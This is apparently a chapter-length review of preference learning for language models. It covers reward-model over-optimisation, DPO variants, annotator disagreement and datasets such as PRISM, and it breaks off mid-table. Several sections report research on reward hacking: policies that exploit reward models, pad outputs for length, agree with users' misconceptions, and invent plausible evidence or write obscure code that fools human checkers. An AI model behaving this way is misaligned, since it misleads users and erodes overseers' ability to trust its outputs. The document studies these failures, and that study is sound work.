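Larger reward models and more data both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the true score, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the best true score for a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

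DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and a third method called SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

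Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. With weak limits on this movement, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so over-optimisation can begin before a model has trained on any pair twice. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO moved less from the reference model than DPO did, and its largest policy showed little or no deterioration. This result on real text supports the theoretical case for IPO, although it covers only summaries and relies on an AI judge. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reward models also fitted these win rates well.

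The usual training metrics, loss and the share of correctly ranked pairs, did not predict which policies of the same size wrote better summaries. A developer therefore has to test new outputs during training to know when to stop. The smaller models also relied more on length, as in the example of padded summaries, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) say the deterioration occurs because many policies fit the same pairs equally well. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no annotator has seen C. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does one that almost always writes C, as long as A and B are equally unlikely. When they trained a network on a single pair in a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that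 were not in the data.

### New judgements for each version of a model

One remedy is to collect new judgements as the model changes, as Lambert advises. Gao and colleagues also recommend this and cite Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which fresh human feedback regularly went into a new reward model. Their curve also gives a rough prediction of the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the true score rises by

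b · d · log k

In the earlier example, splitting the training into two rounds would raise the peak score from 1.8 to 3.0, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. This calculation cannot hold for very many short rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. According to Lambert, the technical reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude show that several stages of training on preferences helped the final models, but he notes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. An improvement from one stage to the next doesn't show how much the newer outputs contributed, because each stage also adds more judgements, and annotators and instructions may improve. To find out, a developer would have to collect equal numbers of new judgements on the old model's outputs and on the new model's,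 then compare the policies trained on each set.

Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely than is usual in reinforcement learning, where it refers to outputs from the latest version of the policy. He uses it for outputs from the same family of models, which tend to be similar in wording and structure. A reward model trained on these outputs is more likely to score the policy's own outputs accurately. He cites RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark study, as evidence that such data work better than popular datasets that combine outputs from many models. Example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not have to come from the same family, since the model only imitates them and does not learn from a contrast between two outputs.

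### When does a fixed dataset beat fresh outputs?

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports a case in which offline DPO did better than online DPO. EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, wrote 64 outputs for each prompt, and an existing reward model from another developer, Skywork, scored them. The chosen output had the highest score, and the rejected one had the score closest to two standard deviations below the average. In the online version, the policy wrote 16 new outputs at a time during training, and the same reward model scored them.

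On Danish tasks, offline training improved the model by about 0.6 points and the gain lasted, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. In offline training, the reward model scored the outputs only once, before the policy had changed. The reward model ranked sixth on RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark rank may not make a reward model safe for online training.

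The paper calls the comparison suggestive because it covers one language and one online method, with a quarter as many outputs per prompt. The experiment compares judging a model's outputs once with judging them repeatedly. It doesn't show that outputs from other models are as good as the trained model's own, because that model wrote all the outputs in the offline dataset.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. They conclude that the origin of the outputs matters more than their quality, but the evidence is weak. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own outputs and 0.2 with aya-3B's. In Danish, aya-3B's outputs led to the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with 1.1. They also tried only one other model, which was smaller, so the origin and quality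 of the outputs changed together.

Whether online training helps probably depends on how accurately the judge assesses the new outputs. Tang and colleagues' preference model was trained on outputs close to those of the starting policy, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away. The Skywork reward model was trained on other data, so it may have been less reliable for EuroLLM from the start. Online training should therefore have the greatest advantage when people, a reliable automatic check or a regularly updated reward model can judge the new outputs. If the only judge is a fixed reward model trained on other data, it may be safer to score the policy's own outputs once and train briefly on the results. Outputs borrowed from other models are the riskiest choice for long offline training, because the policy may rarely write such outputs even at the start.

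### Adding fresh outputs without judging them

Song and colleagues combine stored judgements with new outputs in a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs, while the policy also writes new outputs that nobody judges. These serve only to calculate a KL penalty:

total loss = DPO loss on stored pairs + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with A, B and C, the policy could no longer start writing C without increasing its loss. HyPO needs no reward model, but it is slower than DPO because the policy has to generate text during training.

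| Policy trained on summary comparisons | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while keeping the policies closer to the reference model, though its win rates were still below those reported for PPO. The differences were smaller for a chatbot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before this training, which rose to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered its score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results show that unjudged outputs can limit the damage from training on a fixed dataset, but the policy cannot learn from them which new outputs are good.

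However, a stronger limit is not always better. Wang and Ge argue that the KL constraint in DPO already keeps a policy too close to the stored data when that data is mediocre, as old replies to hotel guests often are. Their alternative restricts which kinds of output the policy can produce, but not how often it produces each one. A good reply that was rare in the data can then become common, but the policy still can't produce replies unlike anything in the data.

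## Which unintended habits does a policy learn from its judges?

Judges sometimes reward a trait that the developer never asked for. The trait becomes a habit of the policy in three steps: the judgements favour it, the reward model or the loss reflects that preference, and training makes the trait more common in the policy's outputs. A policy that writes longer outputs after training hasn't necessarily learned this from its judges, so it matters which steps a study measured. The table covers the main study of each habit.

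| Habit | Do the judgements favour it? | Does the reward model favour it? | Does the policy show more of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the source | Probably, judging by annotators' later choices | Not tested separately | Yes |
| Writing at length | Slightly | Strongly | Yes |
| Agreeing with the user | Somewhat | In some cases | Mixed results |
| Convincing errors | Assumed | Not tested separately | Yes, but the experiment is disputed |

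### Copying

Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four summaries. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 of these judgements, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles.

Annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, beat the policy 55% of the time on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

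One explanation is that copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset. The policy's summaries were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. But this doesn't explain why annotators ranked copied text above summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this is quick. They inferred this shortcut from the results and did not observe it. For Reddit posts, the annotators' choices matched the researchers' only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

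The habit also depended on the starting model. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries, the trained policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. But its summaries were less accurate (11 and 20 out of 30 were accurate), and annotators preferred the copying policy by a wide margin.

Ziegler and colleagues warn against testing a policy with the same annotators who trained it, because a policy that exploits those annotators' shortcuts will pass the test.

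### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured length at all three steps. They used three datasets: WebGPT, which has people's judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which has upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which has conversations in which a model followed instructions to write better and worse outputs. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against each reward model.

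| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer output won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from longer outputs.

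The judgements in WebGPT favour longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most pairs. The longer output had won in most of the pairs that the models learned to predict confidently, and their confident errors usually favoured the longer output. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it when it fails to learn why people preferred an answer.

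They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An output of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5, and one of exactly 156 tokens gets 1. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models beat it 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. By this measure, training on thousands of judgements improved the policy little more than rewarding a target length did.

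The judges in this test were AI models that imitated annotators, and they may favour length themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight outputs from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while outputs from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its outputs with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

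The bias was hard to remove. Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward often stopped the policy from improving at all. Changing the data worked better, but not on every dataset. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter outputs won equally often. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length, and the policy's outputs shrank to 148 tokens. The AI judges preferred these outputs to the ordinary PPO policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even with balanced pairs.

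They also tried adding pairs in which the chosen output answered the prompt, even if badly, and the rejected one had been written for a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without making any of the reward models less accurate. The resulting policy beat the ordinary one on Stack, roughly matched it on WebGPT and lost to it on RLCD.

Lambert now considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy. But a reward model's correction for length can still be lost in training, as happened when Matrenok and colleagues used DPO. AI judges aren't necessarily more robust than people, either. Jahan and colleagues examined AI judges for biases towards length and position, and showed that deliberately altered answers could mislead the judges.

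### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with the judgements. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the two outputs in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the model

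P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is +1 if output A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α shows how much a feature matters when the others are held constant. If α is 0.24, for example, having more of that feature raises an output's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which is about the largest effect they found. These 23 features predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices on new pairs, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

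Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which output won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an output win. Training on the dataset therefore rewards both, and can push the policy either way when they conflict.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same human judgements, gave a persuasive output that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates sycophancy, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the reward model may have scored the agreeing outputs higher for their detail. The agreeing output usually scored lower than corrections that explained the error, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored higher 45%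 of the time.

People also mostly preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but they too were less reliable on difficult misconceptions. The test was deliberately hard, because the judges could not look anything up and the responses that agreed with the misconception were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. However, none of the judges was the user who held the misconception, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their verdicts more reliable. When users rate responses themselves, such as with a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, the rater may be the person who holds the misconception.

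The effect on the policy was mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 outputs from an earlier Claude, agreement with users' wrong answers and repetition of their mistakes both fell. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

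Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange to the reward model's input in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The reward model then selected less sycophantic outputs than it had without this exchange.

More recent work describes a weaker and less uniform effect in the judgements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of four datasets in which the preferred outputs were only slightly more sycophantic than the others. The paper's own analysis covers HH-RLHF, votes from the website Chatbot Arena and a dataset called Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred outputs were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs there was no difference. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This narrows Sharma and colleagues' explanation without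 refuting it, since judges can be right to favour agreement in most conversations and still reward it in some where the user is wrong.

### Errors that convince a judge in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a policy can learn to seem correct without becoming more correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, based either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's verdicts on similar arguments.

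In the second task, a model of the same size wrote programs. A trial had shown that people checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

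| | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, verdicts on arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs that judges approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate. The trained question-answering policy invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and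 their mistakes misled people far less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup caused much of this. The code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward models never received the passage. Neither the policy nor its reward model could therefore determine which answer was right, so training could reward only plausible arguments. When they repeated the training, the policy ended up giving the same letter for about 98% of questions.

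Chandna and colleagues then restored the full passages for both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. They reran only the version based on Arena votes, where training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the missing text.

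Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues say that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the shortened passages. Their criticism is convincing for the question-answering task, where the experiment shows what a policy learns if it cannot learn to be right, but less conclusive for the programming task. About a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. They also did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that a policy trained on human feedback has an incentive to mislead.

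### Finding habits nobody thought to look for

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so their method could only find traits they had thought of. Newer methods look for traits without a preset list. *What's in my human feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning readable descriptions of preference data, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents one for describing in readable terms what a preference model has learned.

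*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method for automatically finding features that can be written as short phrases, then fitting a linear model to show how much each of 50 features contributes to a preference. In HH-RLHF, the features that helped an output most were educational content (coefficient 0.283) and clear, distinct sections (0.206). In SHP, which comes from Reddit votes, they were conveying surprise (0.217), length and detail (0.170), and a direct style (0.144).

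The two datasets therefore push a policy towards different writing styles, although both are meant to record which output is better. A developer who combines them gets a mixture of styles that neither group of judges chose. These coefficients describe only the judgements, so they do not show how much training on them would change a policy.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines a reward model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks that activity down into many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. GPT-4o then describes what the texts that activate each feature have in common. The features that rise with human preference include one for structured calculation and programming and another for privacy, respect and responsible communication. This method could reveal an unwanted habit before the policy learns it,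 but GPT-4o's descriptions may be wrong, and a correlation between a feature and human preference doesn't prove that the feature caused the preference.

### Arena votes as training data

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read outputs from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. It ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Developers also train models on such votes, although the voters get no instruction in judging outputs and, according to Wen and colleagues, often spend only about a minute on a comparison.

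In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million comparisons on the site. They estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure how much the data help, they trained a model on mixtures with different proportions of Arena data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena Hard, a benchmark of prompts from the site.

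Arena replied that this isn't evidence about its own rankings, because Arena Hard uses an AI judge and no human votes. It also maintains that a model's Arena score can't rise much unless the model itself improves substantially. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as published at the NeurIPS conference, still gives the 112% figure and names the benchmark beside it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the rankings and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters models in them.

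Arena is right that the experiment doesn't measure how human voters would react, but it does show that training on these data greatly improves results on similar prompts. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers are fitting their models to the site rather than improving them in general, but either could raise a model's score on one benchmark.

Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets gives better evidence on general ability. Training on Arena votes from 2023 lowered their model's average score and made it much less safe, with both DPO and PPO. The result may not hold for current data because the votes are early and the model is older, but it shows that a policy can learn what voters like and become worse at what they don't test.

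### Preference or mistake?

People want some of these traits. A longer answer can be more informative, a copied sentence is usually accurate, and a user who is right deserves agreement. If a developer treats every one of these traits as a fault, the policy may lose something useful. When Singhal and colleagues removed the advantage of length from the WebGPT data, the reward model could hardly predict people's choices any more.

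Sharma and colleagues held other features constant, which shows whether judges favour a trait for itself. Testing whether they are right to favour it requires a standard other than their own choices. Wen and colleagues had correct answers and complete sets of tests, so they could count the wrong outputs that people accepted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* separates cases where the user's claim is valid from those where it isn't. Judges may reasonably prefer agreement when the claim is valid, but preferring it when the claim is invalid is a mistake that training can pass on.

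For the many tasks that have no correct answer, a developer can give judges more time or information and ask them again, much as the researchers in Stiennon et al. settled most of their disagreements by discussing them. If judges still prefer the longer output after being told that its extra paragraphs only repeat the first, the developer has better reason to treat their preference for length as real. If they change their minds, the developer should not train the policy on their original judgements.

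## What happens when judges disagree?

Some disagreements between judges go away with more time or information, but others remain because the judges want different things. Most preference datasets store only one judgement per pair, which hides these disagreements.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined each annotator's judgements in two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which output was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs in which everyone had at most a slight preference.

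### Carelessness, ambiguity and different needs

Some disagreements are mistakes, as when an annotator overlooks a false claim or picks an output without caring which one wins. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some judgements reflect no underlying preference.

In other cases the prompt has more than one reasonable reading. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a reliable database, while another displayed a command line and waited for input. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963.

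Finally, judges may understand the prompt in the same way and still want different outputs. When two models were asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better. Using expert judges does not always prevent disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement between mental health experts to the different professional frameworks they apply.

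Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified a sample of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand. Different preferences about the amount of detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the outputs, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. A disagreement can have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another on the classification (κ of about 0.59).

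A single round of judgements often can't show why annotators disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. The variation is probably random if annotators change their minds when they see the same pair again, and it is systematic if the same people keep choosing the shorter output.

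### How training treats a split vote

A majority vote produces the same label whether five judges split three to two or all agree. Some developers discard contested pairs instead. Wang and colleagues did so for HelpSteer3 because they thought such tasks were too subjective or that annotators had missed something, though only the second reason suggests a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats conflicting labels as noise and estimates that noise affects nearly half the labels in the worst public dataset. Yet the paper says that ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Neither label is necessarily wrong for such prompts.

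A single reward model has a similar effect because it gives each output one score for everyone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. When annotators agreed which output was better, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two outputs on the five-point scale. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was still 1.34. Training therefore pushes the policy towards one side's preferred output almost as strongly as towards an output that everyone prefers.

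### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 60% of judges prefer output A, which benefits them by 1 unit more than B, and 40% prefer B, which benefits them by 10 units more than A. If each judge reliably picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then learns

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

But the average extra benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B, so B is better by 3.4. The comparisons don't record the sizes of these benefits, 1 and 10. Training can also increase the majority's advantage. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the best policy for these scores with β = 0.1 writes A 98% of the time.

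*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best possible average benefit by the trained policy's average benefit. This ratio, called the distortion, is 4/0.6, or about 6.7, for a policy that always writes A.

Less consistent judges would give a better result here. If each judge's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefit as the hidden score, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time because they hardly care, while the others would almost always pick B. A would then win about 44% of the comparisons, giving B a learned advantage of 0.25. B now correctly ranks above A, though the gap is still far too small. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes probabilistic choices of this sort, which allow more optimistic guarantees than perfectly consistent choices do.

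### Preference learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the judge is and which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count if the model can represent any set of scores and the data cover all pairs equally.

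The Borda count is a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. When judges rank outputs, an output's score is equivalent to the share of judges who prefer it to another output, averaged over all the others. With only two outputs, the one that most judges prefer wins, but adding a third can change which of the two scores higher.

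Suppose 60% of judges rank the outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the judges against each of the others, so its average is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 0.7. The reward model scores B highest, although most judges prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. Adding or removing a poor output can therefore change which of two good ones the policy learns to write.

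The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need.

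Preference learning ranks outputs by average benefit if people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every output. This condition fails in the grant example, where a few people have far more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always rank outputs correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The example with A and B assumes that one person's 10 units are worth ten times another person's 1. Many economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can make such comparisons. Scores don't remove the difficulty, because a person who gives extreme scores may care more or may just use the scale that way. Correcting for scoring habits, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, also erases any real difference in how much people care. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a policy that follows the most intense preferences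 could serve a dangerous minority.

### Two datasets that record who judged

To study these differences, researchers need to know which judgements came from the same person. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched the UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and balanced the other samples by region and, where possible, gender. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired annotators for Community Alignment through a data-labelling platform.

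| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per judge | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Judges per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then had up to six conversations on topics of their choice, including some about their values and some about controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four outputs from a pool of 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They had no guidelines on what makes an output good.

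Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on whom they asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are due to chance, since rankings based on only 100 people varied widely. In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. When 100 white participants picked the model for everyone, the sample as a whole did at least as well as when a representative 100 picked it, but non-white participants did worse.

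PRISM has diverse judges, but its outputs may be too similar to show what the judges disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries through YouGov, asking them to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The responses were written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and personal freedom or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The usual English outputs of 21 models were almost all secular and favoured personal freedom, which matched the preferences of only 41% of respondents. A set of four outputs sampled from one model included a traditional one just 15% of the time, so even diverse judges would usually have no traditional output to choose.

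Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn these values from PRISM's prompts and outputs. An AI judge relabelled the outputs by choosing whichever better expressed a given value, and they trained Llama models on the results. With PRISM's original outputs, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more than the starting model did only about half the time, no better than chance. They then told a single model to write four outputs at once that represented diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional output to 60%, and the fine-tuned models' win rates over the starting model to around 70–90%. The same AI judge labelled the training data and evaluated the models, so the experiment shows that varied outputs make a preference learnable but doesn't show that people would like the resulting models.

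Community Alignment used this technique. At the start of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different outputs and one ordinary Llama output. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The instruction brings out differences in values, but it may not reveal disagreements about things like length or tone.

### Keeping every judge's label

The simplest remedy is to store every judgement and train on all of them. This means paying for several judgements of each pair, and Stiennon and colleagues preferred to spend the money on more pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training a Bradley–Terry model on all of MultiPref's labels lowered its average confidence on undisputed pairs from 79% to 67%, but the model still did not separate them properly from disputed pairs.

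Chua and colleagues let judges accept more than one output. Twenty Malaysians marked each of three outputs as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two outputs won a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard an output that most judges accepted. But this is weak evidence of different cultural perspectives. The participants accepted 65% of all outputs, and if each verdict were an independent 65% chance, at least two outputs would still win a majority on about 80% of prompts.

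### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each output. In one version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the chance is 92%. With spreads of 2, it falls to 64%. A wide spread marks an output that judges are likely to disagree about.

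They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the harmful output for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model, which predicts the probability of each of several scores, did so for only 13% when they ranked outputs by a score low enough that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeded it. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When they ranked outputs by the distributional model's average prediction instead, it preferred the harmful output for 32% of jailbreak prompts, more than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the pessimistic ranking. The drawback of this ranking is that a small group's objections can outweigh a large group's benefit.

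Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined a distributional model with all the individual labels. The combination was better at telling disputed pairs from undisputed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) first removes logically inconsistent labels as errors, then models the remaining differences as a distribution. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a mean and a spread, and its tests require datasets with several labels per pair. None of these methods predicts which users will like an output, so a policy that serves everyone still needs some way to choose between outputs that users disagree about.

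### A policy for each group or person

Developers can also train the policy to write different outputs for different people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second received a description of the user in its prompt, and some versions of it used a model other than this Llama. The third was the same Llama model with DPO training on everyone's PRISM judgements. The fourth was a personal version of the Llama model, which had similar training but also learned ten vectors for each user that it reads before the prompt.

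| Model | Favourite first output | Rating after the conversation, compared with unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – |
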